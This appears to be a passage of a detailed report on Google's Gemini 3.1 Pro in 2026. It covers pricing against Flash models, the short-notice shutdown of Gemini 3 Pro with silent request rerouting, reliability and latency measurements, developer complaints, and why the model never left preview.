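By the end of September, Flash had overtaken 3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, where 3.8 Flash scored 41 and 3.1 Pro scored 30. (The 57 that 3.1 Pro scored in February came from an older, easier version of the index.) Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* also recommends that developers move from 3.1 Pro to 3.6 Flash for writing code, working with images and running agents with many steps.

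Many developers agreed. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026) describes a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where one person wrote, "Flash is the new Pro, try it first". Another thought 3.8 Flash, at its high thinking level, was better than 3.1 Pro. A third was switching gradually and testing each use. That developer had found that the newer models did worse on some tasks, but was satisfied with Flash overall.

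The developer who started the discussion, waldrews, disagreed. His company uses Gemini to process millions of cases, and a single case's documents can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. He thought Flash wrote well and could handle the length, but that complicated rules and a low tolerance for invented facts still required a larger model. When someone suggested having several agents check each other's work, he replied that this suited interactive programming better than his own work, where the cost depends partly on getting the answer right the first time.

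Test results give his view some support. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the index, uses factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed in 61% of such cases in May, compared with 50% for 3.1 Pro in February. Argon, a much stronger model overall, guessed far less often than 3.1 Pro, but its share of correct answers was five percentage points lower. A model can therefore score well on the index and still know fewer facts than 3.1 Pro.

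Coding results depend on the test. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *The End of Cheap Flash*, Google reported that 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work by typing commands. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that 3.1 Pro beat 3.5 Flash 55 to 45 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, which adds scientific programming and uses a different version of Terminal-Bench. Google acknowledges that people preferred the layout and styling of earlier models to those of 3.6 Flash. In AnimWeb-Bench, 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro scored almost the same at rebuilding animated web pages.

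These results make Flash the better starting point for most programs, especially agents. They don't show which model is better for waldrews, because none of them measures how reliably a model applies complicated rules to a thousand pages. He would have to test both on his own documents.

The price difference shows how much better 3.1 Pro would have to be to be worth its higher price. A long request costs about $1.05 less with 3.8 Flash in December. Suppose each wrong answer costs $20 to find and correct (an invented figure). Flash could then make five more mistakes per hundred documents than 3.1 Pro and still be cheaper, or four more after its price doubles in January. If a mistake costs $1,000, as it might in a legal or medical case, one extra mistake per thousand documents would cancel nearly all of the saving.

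The company could also run Flash twice on each document and send the document to a person or a stronger model only when the two answers differ. Two runs cost 49 cents, well under half the price of one run with 3.1 Pro. But this catches only some mistakes, because a model that misreads a rule may misread it the same way both times.

### When was 3.1 Pro still the cheaper choice in December?

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost never cheap for what it did on prompts over 200,000 tokens. Neon cost less, and Carbon was much stronger at about the same price. To justify choosing 3.1 Pro, a developer would need evidence that it was better at the particular job or used far fewer thinking tokens.

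For shorter prompts, 3.1 Pro filled a narrow price gap in Google's range, above Hydrogen and the Flash models but below Neon and Carbon. It made sense for tasks that the cheaper models got wrong and 3.1 Pro got right. Artificial Analysis compared its rates in November with those of other models in the same price range. Its input rate matched the median of $2, and its output rate was 20% above the median of $10.

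Even in that gap, failures can cancel out Gemini 3.1 Pro's saving over Neon. If both models use the same number of tokens and the developer repeats a request until it works, the average cost of a correct answer is the price of a request divided by the success rate. At a 95% success rate, Neon costs 6.3 cents per correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro has to succeed at least 70% of the time to match that, which is likely for simple summaries but less likely for agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test of command-line work, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4%, compared with 57% for Argon.

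Developers with a small program that already worked on 3.1 Pro also had a reason to keep it, because the savings from switching might not cover the cost of rewriting and retesting their prompts. A thousand ordinary requests a month cost $44 with 3.1 Pro and $15 with 3.8 Flash, or $30 from January, so switching saved $14 to $29 a month. Developers starting a new program had no prompts to rewrite and could first try 3.8 Flash or Hydrogen on the Gemini API's free tier.

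## What happened to those who built on the preview?

Developers who had built on Gemini 3 Pro got 11 days' notice that Google would shut it down. The replacement Google offered, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been out for a week when the notice came, and some developers could not get it to answer reliably.

### From notice to shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 before |
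| 26 February | Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro | 0 |
| 6 March | Planned switch of the gemini-pro-latest alias to 3.1 Pro | 8 after |
| 9 March | Shutdown on the Gemini API and in AI Studio | 11 after |
| 26 March | Reported shutdown on Vertex AI | 28 after |

Google confirms the announcement and the 9 March shutdown in its release notes for the Gemini API. The date of the alias switch comes from a notice that Google posted on its developer forum. The release notes have an entry for January's alias switch but none for this one.

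The Vertex AI date is less certain. LLM Gateway's *Gemini 3 Pro (Preview)*, a third-party page on the model's price and status, lists the model as deprecated there on 27 February and deactivated on 26 March. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026) do not mention the retirement. The date is plausible, though, because Google Cloud gave customers 30 days to move off some image and video previews at around the same time.

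The shutdown on the Gemini API caused a dispute over Google's two-week minimum notice for previews. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, the forum thread under Google's notice, one developer asked Google to wait until at least 12 March, the earliest date that met the minimum. Google had given 11 days' notice, three days too few, and only six of those were full working days.

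Gemini 3 Pro got less than two weeks' notice, which was unusually short for Google. The company's release notes up to 13 October give both notice and shutdown dates for several other preview models and agents retired in 2026, and those got 15 to 42 days' notice.

Someone apparently on Google's staff replied in the thread that developers' projects, keys and saved prompts would remain. They also asked one developer for details of the errors he was getting from 3.1 Pro, but did not mention the two-week rule. Near the end of *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a user reported that Google seemed to have postponed the shutdown, then added the correction "It's gone now".

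The short notice was a particular problem for anyone who needed the same model over a long period. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview vs. 3.1 Pro Preview*, a researcher studying how prompt wording affects reasoning had already collected results from Gemini 3 Pro and could only continue with 3.1 Pro. Any difference between the early and late results might then come from the model rather than the prompts. The researcher could avoid this by repeating the early experiments on 3.1 Pro.

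### Requests for the old model went to the new one

Some companies that sell access to AI models told developers that programs using the old model ID would stop working. Jessie (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* on 28 February that all calls to the old ID would fail. ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9* later told readers that their calls "started failing that Monday morning", but it included no error message or test.

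Google's release notes contradict this. According to the 9 March entry, gemini-3-pro-preview "now points to" gemini-3.1-pro-preview, so a program still using the old ID should have received answers from 3.1 Pro. The vendors' mistake is understandable, because the apparent staff member who replied on the forum had also said that the old ID would return an error.

Google had probably done something similar before. In a 2025 forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a user said that Google had silently redirected one preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the next, except on Vertex AI.

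Automatic routing keeps a program running, but it can hide a change the developer needs to know about. Suppose an insurer uses Gemini 3 Pro to summarise claims, and its developer has adjusted the prompt until each summary fits a form field that holds 700 characters. After the switch, 3.1 Pro might write slightly longer summaries, and the form would cut off the last sentence. Google's servers would still report every request as successful, so the insurer might not notice until someone needed the missing sentence.

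Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown because a shutdown produces errors on the first day, whereas a reroute produces normal-looking answers from a different model, possibly at a different price. Firerun was writing about a later and larger change, in which Google moved requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Flash model. The move from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro was milder because the token rates and the main limits stayed the same. A chatbot for casual questions can probably tolerate a silent change of model, but a program that checks medical records should stop until someone has tested the new one.

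Routing also limits the benefit of using an exact model ID, which protected a program for only three days after the alias switched on 6 March. Requests to a stable model can be rerouted too. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August and began routing its requests to 3.8 Flash on 8 October, 56 days later. The release notes contain no earlier warning of that change.

### Slow answers and failed requests

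The first complaints about 3.1 Pro's reliability came on launch day. Willison waited 104 seconds for a reply to "hi". Some of his other tests failed because of high demand or timeouts. He assumed these were temporary launch problems.

Developers were still reporting errors after Google announced the retirement of 3 Pro. One developer in the migration thread had received only "unavailable" errors for days, despite being in Tier 3, the highest usage tier. The error code, 503, meant that Google's servers were overloaded, so a higher personal limit would not have helped. Another developer's Android app kept timing out, but it had done the same with Gemini 3 Pro. A third reported that batch requests never finished. A user in *Where did Gemini 3 Pro go?* complained that 3.1 Pro often thought for 20 minutes and then timed out, even for small changes.

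These reports show that some people had serious problems, but not how common the problems were, since people whose requests work have little reason to post on a support forum. Some figures also look more general than they are. ModelsLab, which sells a competing service, wrote that the wait for the first token had "spikes reaching 104 seconds", the same time Willison reported for one request on launch day. ModelsLab named no other source for the figure.

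Measurements of the model's speed are more consistent. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 114 output tokens per second at launch, about 10 fewer than for Gemini 3 Pro. LMSpeed, a site that compares models, listed 133 in June, and Tabbit (2026) gave 121 in September, citing Artificial Analysis. At any of these speeds, the model writes a 500-token answer in less than five seconds.

Most of the wait came before the answer began. LMSpeed listed 28.68 seconds until the first token of the answer, compared with 4.95 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash. The wait had not shortened by the autumn. In September, Tabbit reported 32.45 seconds and attributed the delay to the model's long reasoning. At September's speed, the model could generate about 3,900 thinking tokens in 32 seconds, which would cost 4.7 cents. A lower thinking level should shorten the wait.

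Average speeds don't account for failed requests. The best available figure for those comes from Design for Online's *Google*, a page of live statistics for the model, which showed average uptime of 94.6% across two Google services in June. At that rate, the model would be unavailable for about 39 hours in a 30-day month. The page updates every half hour, so the figure may reflect a bad day rather than a typical month, but it is still low enough that a business should plan for failures.

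### Was 3.1 Pro a worse writer than 3 Pro?

Most of the complaints about quality came from people who used Gemini for creative writing. One user in the migration thread, who wrote scenarios, found 3.1 Pro much worse, "especially in humor". Another said its Japanese was very poor compared with 3 Pro's and pointed to a lower score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, but did not give the scores. A user who summarised long transcripts found its writing stiff.

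The opening post of *Google Is Actively Downgrading Its Own Best Model* made the case at greater length. Its author called 3.1 Pro "tighter, drier, more constrained" in stories and dialogue, and wanted Google to keep both models. Someone in the same thread who had used the two side by side gave a more careful comparison, finding 3 Pro better at starting a scene and setting its mood, and 3.1 Pro better at developing an existing scene. This user got better results by alternating between them than by using either alone. The same comparison, word for word, also appears in the migration thread, so the two posts reflect one person's experience.

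Other people disagreed. In *Feedback*, a forum thread about creative writing, someone who had written long stories with Gemini since August 2024 called 3 Pro "unusable" and said 3.1 had fixed many of its faults, but still preferred Gemini 2.5 to both. TechRadar's AI editor noticed no lack of empathy in 3.1 Pro after a short test, but thought it was too early to be sure.

Gemini 3 Pro also had technical faults. Vercel removed it from v0, its tool for building apps, because the model was "really prone to infinite loops" that Vercel could not fix, according to a reply in *Gemini 3 is Missing*, a thread on Vercel's community forum. Vercel switched to Claude Opus. The customer who had asked about the removal was not satisfied and called Gemini 3 the best coding experience he had ever had.

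3.1 Pro scores higher than 3 Pro on tests with right and wrong answers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives 3.1 Pro 156 on its overall capability index and 3 Pro 153. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, 3.1 Pro scored 76% and 3 Pro scored 73%. The largest gain was in hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than 3 Pro's. 3.1 Pro's rate was 50%, so 3 Pro's must have been about 88%.

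The writers could still be right despite these scores, because a model can become better at fixing bugs and worse at jokes. The style probably did change, since even the person who valued both models described 3 Pro as livelier. Whether most readers would prefer the older model's stories is unknown, and none of the forum users described judging the writing without knowing which model produced it. For factual work, where an invented answer does more harm than a dull sentence, 3.1 Pro was the better choice.

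### How to build on a preview more safely

A developer should use an exact model ID and start testing a replacement as soon as it comes out. Developers who tried 3.1 Pro on launch day had 18 days to compare it with 3 Pro on the Gemini API. Those who waited for the shutdown notice had 11 days, and those who found out only when their results changed could no longer make the comparison unless they had saved 3 Pro's answers.

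*Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google's cloud forum, recommends repeating the same quality tests on the new model and then checking that it can handle the program's normal traffic. If the results are worse, the developer adjusts the prompts before giving customers the new model. The traffic test was especially relevant to 3.1 Pro, which could give good answers in a trial and still return 503 errors on a busy day. For critical programs, Google Cloud also advises online evaluation, checking the model's answers while customers are using it. Running a few saved prompts every day would also help, because a sudden change in the answers might be the first sign of automatic routing.

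The makers of Zed, a code editor, updated their software to prepare for the change. Feldman's *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview* describes removing the old model from Zed's menu and updating the tests. He also redirected existing 3 Pro settings to 3.1 Pro, so users did not have to change anything. This had the same effect as Google's routing, but Zed announced it in its release notes.

Programs also need to retry failed requests, with a longer pause each time. Failures tend to come together, so three in a row are more likely than the roughly 1 in 6,350 chance that a 5.4% failure rate would give if each attempt were independent. ModelsLab's sample code makes three attempts with pauses of one and two seconds, which might get past a brief fault but not an overload lasting hours. Work that isn't urgent can wait in a queue.

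The time limit for each attempt also needs care. ModelsLab recommends 60 seconds, which would have cut off Willison's pelican request long before the model finished reasoning. Its sample fallback code, which switches to a second model when the first fails, allows only 30 seconds. 3.1 Pro typically took about that long to begin its answer, so the program could abandon many requests that were working normally.

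The fallback has to be good enough for the job. ModelsLab's example, Llama 3.1 70B, is an older open-weight model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, so it cannot accept a 300,000-token document that 3.1 Pro could read. A developer has to test the fallback with the same prompts and retest it when those prompts change. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* quotes a developer who pointed out that fallbacks take engineering time. For a small internal tool, it may take less work to show an error message and let people try again later.

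## Did Gemini 3.1 Pro become generally available?

As of 3 December 2026, Google's release notes listed no general release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than nine months after Google promised one "soon". They also listed no shutdown date, so developers could still use the preview but could not tell how long it would last.

Google's notes for the Gemini API, as they stood on 25 October, ended with an entry for 13 October. Releasebot's feed of the same notes runs from 27 October to 3 December. A general release in the day or two between the two records is very unlikely, because it would have created a new model ID. A preview does not keep its ID when it becomes stable, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum. In May, for example, gemini-3.1-flash-lite replaced gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview. A stable 3.1 Pro would presumably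 have been called gemini-3.1-pro, and no entry mentions that name. Looking for that ID is also a way to check any price list that describes 3.1 Pro as generally available.

Google's model pages match the notes. On 22 August, Google's Gemini API documentation listed both of the model's IDs as "Preview". On 27 August, its cloud documentation listed them as "Public preview", with no retirement date.

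### What Google made generally available instead

Between 7 May and 18 November, Google made ten other general-purpose Gemini models generally available. The last column of the table lists any later withdrawals from the Gemini API that Google had announced by 3 December.

| General release in 2026 | Model | Later withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None listed |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Requests go to 3.6 Flash from 8 October |
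| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | None listed |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Requests go to 3.8 Flash from 8 October |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | None listed |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Requests go to Carbon from 15 December |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | None listed |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | None listed |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | None listed |

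Of these models, only 3.1 Flash-Lite has an earlier preview in the release notes. From 3.5 Flash onwards, Google stopped using public previews for its main text models, and it tested Argon privately. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Google gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September and said it would widen access after more testing. The general release followed 13 days later.

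A generally available model could still be replaced quickly on the Gemini API. Argon will have been available under its own ID for 63 days when Google starts redirecting requests for it to Carbon. Google's notice, carried in Releasebot's feed, came two weeks before the change, the minimum Google promises for preview models. Google says existing programs will keep working, but warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so answers may cost more and take longer.

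By comparison, gemini-3.1-pro-preview had kept its ID for more than nine months, so small developers using the Gemini API lost little from the lack of a general release. It mattered much more to companies that could not use a preview because of their own rules or requirements about where their data had to stay.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

Those companies had reason to expect a new Pro model in the summer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at its developer conference in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mills writes only that Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June, and that people widely expected it to be 3.5 Pro, which did not come out that month.

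In July, 3.5 Pro appeared on the comparison site Arena for 30 minutes. One user had time to run only one SVG test. The model was rumoured to launch on 17 July with a context window of two million tokens, twice the size of 3.1 Pro's.

Bloomberg then reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, partly because of its coding performance (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). A fuller retelling, 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, put the delay at several months and said that Google had updated the training data at the end of June to improve the model's coding, with disappointing results. It also described a shortage of computing power and the loss of skilled staff.

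On 11 August, 凤凰网 reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had suggested Google had shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Google announced Argon seven weeks later, and Mills wrote that day that 3.5 Pro "never came out". The release notes up to 3 December have no entry for it. Google may have used some of the work on 3.5 Pro in Gemini 4, but none of these reports confirms that.

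### The end of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Until Argon's release, a company that needed a stable Pro model had to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dated from June 2025. On 1 May 2026, Google Cloud's list of stable Gemini models included no Gemini 3 models. Google was already planning to retire 2.5 Pro by then, although it kept changing the date.

The retirement date was at one point 17 June 2026. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a developer with a live product noted that the possible replacements, including 3.1 Pro, were still previews, and asked whether Google recommended moving to one of them until a stable version came out. The 1 May list then gave 16 October as the earliest possible retirement date on Google Cloud.

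On 18 September, Google limited the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had actively used them before. It said it was not deprecating them and would serve them "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and removed it from AI Studio. From 1 December, it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged 3.8 Flash's rates.

Google replaced its last stable Pro model of the 2.5 generation with a Flash model, even though 3.1 Pro was available in preview. A likely reason is that moving users from a stable model to a preview would have left them with weaker guarantees than they had signed up for.

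The switch could also break programs. Google's November notice, in Releasebot's feed, lists several differences between the two models:

- Developers choose a thinking level and can no longer set a budget of thinking tokens.
- The new model does not accept sampling parameters, which control how varied its wording is.
- A program can no longer write the opening of the model's answer for it to continue.
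- Function calling follows different validation rules.

Firerun reported that some requests with the old settings return an error, and it considered phone apps the most exposed to this problem. A company can correct the model ID on its own server in one update, but an app that stores the ID on the phone keeps sending the old one until the user installs a new version.

Between 18 September and 13 October, the 3.1 preview was the only Pro model new customers could use on the Gemini API, because 2.5 Pro was closed to them and Argon was still in its private trial. Existing customers could stay on 2.5 Pro, but it was an old model by then. Its general release came almost 16 months before Argon's.

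### The complaint on Hacker News

In mid-September, waldrews, the developer whose company processes millions of long cases, asked on Hacker News, "Did Google kill its enterprise workhorse model?" *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* describes the discussion.

His company relied on Gemini for documents of around a thousand pages, or about 300,000 tokens. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing quite like it, even at more than ten times the price after adjusting for how models count tokens. But Google was about to retire 2.5 Pro, and 3.1 Pro was "bizarrely still not in General Availability status", so he could not use 3.1 Pro for US-restricted work, which typically means the data has to stay in the United States.

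According to a reply in *Unable to access Vertex AI Gemini 3 pro preview*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, Google serves previews from the global endpoint and does not guarantee where it keeps or processes the data until general availability. A developer in the thread had found an address containing "eu" that answered requests for Gemini 3 and asked whether it kept data in the European Union. The reply warned that it might not, even though the address worked. So waldrews could not settle the question with a successful test request either.

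European companies had the same problem. According to the opening post of *Gemini 3.x models in european locations*, the 2.5 models had reached European locations within a couple of months of their announcement. The author wrote that location would decide whether many businesses there used Gemini or a rival from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Waldrews expected 2.5 Pro to disappear in October. He had probably seen Google Cloud's date of 16 October, which was the earliest it could retire the model. On the Gemini API, 2.5 Pro remained available until the end of November.

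Google offered generally available Gemini 3 models on regional endpoints, so the stable Flash models would have solved part of his problem, but he did not trust Flash with complicated rules. Two commenters, torvin92 and kennywinker, thought the retirement of 2.5 Pro proved the case for open-weight models. Torvin92 called an API a dependency that its users do not control.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the data in the country and use the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the hardware and find a model that processes 300,000 tokens accurately. For millions of cases, that is a large project with an uncertain result, so it was better suited to a long-term plan than to an October deadline.

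When Google announced Argon, a commenter in another Hacker News discussion asked the company not to switch off the old stable Pro model before a new one was generally available. Argon became generally available seven weeks before 2.5 Pro's requests moved to Flash, so waldrews had time to test a stable replacement. He would still have had to confirm that Google offered Argon on a US endpoint.

### How long did earlier previews last?

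No other preview in this table lasted as long as 3.1 Pro's. The dates for 2026 come from Google's release notes.

| Model | Start of preview | End of preview | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 April 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 74 days | General release |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 days | Shutdown |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 189 days | General release |
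| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None by 3 December | 287 days so far | Still a preview |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 91 days | General release |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 65 days | General release |

The best comparison is with 2.5 Pro, the last Pro model for text to move from preview to general availability. By 3 December, 3.1 Pro had been in preview almost four times as long as 2.5 Pro was. At 2.5 Pro's pace, it would have become generally available on 4 May.

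Google also treated the two models differently during preview. It released two more versions of 2.5 Pro in those 74 days before making it stable, which signalled its confidence that the model could handle what VentureBeat's *Google launches production-ready Gemini 2.5 AI models to challenge OpenAI's enterprise dominance* called "mission-critical business applications". In August, Google's model page still listed February 2026 as the latest update for 3.1 Pro. Six months without a new version suggests that Google had stopped preparing the model for general release, although it could have improved its servers without changing the model.

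Gemini 3 Flash had a similar history. Google released it as a preview on 17 December 2025, and the release notes list no general release. When Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether a stable version would follow, he or she was referred to 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Developers who had built on 3 Flash therefore had to switch to a different model, and test it, to get a stable version.

### Why was there no general release?

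Google explained at launch why it was starting with a preview, but it did not explain in its launch post or release notes why the general release never followed. The possible reasons are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

Google said in the launch post that it wanted further progress on agentic work before the general release, so it may have decided that 3.1 Pro did not improve enough. Bloomberg's report about 3.5 Pro fits that explanation, because writing and correcting code is one of the main uses of agents. But the report was about a different model, and Google sold 3.1 Pro for agent work throughout the year.

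A shortage of computing capacity is another plausible explanation. Google gave capacity as the reason for closing the 2.5 models to new users in September. It has not said the same about 3.1 Pro, but developers often got errors from overloaded servers, and a general release would have come with stronger promises about reliability. However, Google let free users of the Gemini app choose 3.1 Pro until 9 October. If capacity had been the only obstacle, Google could have ended free access sooner and reserved the model for paying customers.

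The quick succession of models explains more of the record. By late May, Google was promising a replacement in June. A stable release on Google Cloud is a long commitment (at least sixteen months for 2.5 Pro), so Google had little reason to make one for a model it expected to replace within weeks. When 3.5 Pro was delayed, Google probably still thought the next Pro model was close enough to wait for. By October, it had Argon and no longer needed a stable 3.1 Pro.

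The switch from 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4 would have prolonged that wait. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Argon followed months of delays and a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. Mills also cites earlier Axios reporting that poor morale among the lab's employees contributed to the delay. These accounts help explain why no successor arrived in the summer, but they do not show that anyone at Google decided to keep 3.1 Pro in preview.

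Google's fast release pace alone does not easily explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro never became generally available. Google made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stable on 7 May and released its successor only 75 days later, so a short expected life did not always prevent a general release. Cost may explain the difference, since a small model is cheap to keep running for years, while a large one ties up hardware that Google needs for newer models. Most likely, Google expected to replace 3.1 Pro soon and did not want to reserve capacity for it in the meantime.

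### How might the preview end?

If Google had announced a shutdown on 4 December with the minimum two weeks' notice, the preview could have closed as early as 18 December. Google gave less than two weeks' notice for Gemini 3 Pro in March.

It is harder to predict whether a program that still uses the old ID would get an error or be redirected to another model. The reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung said that requests for a retired model fail with a 404 ("not found") error and do not move to a newer model unless the program uses an alias. But Google has often redirected requests instead, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in March, for 2.5 Pro in December, and on 6 November for the preview of Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns text and other data into lists of numbers for searching. Developers should prepare for both outcomes.

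The destination would also affect the bill, because an ordinary request costs less with 3.8 Flash than with 3.1 Pro, and more with Carbon.
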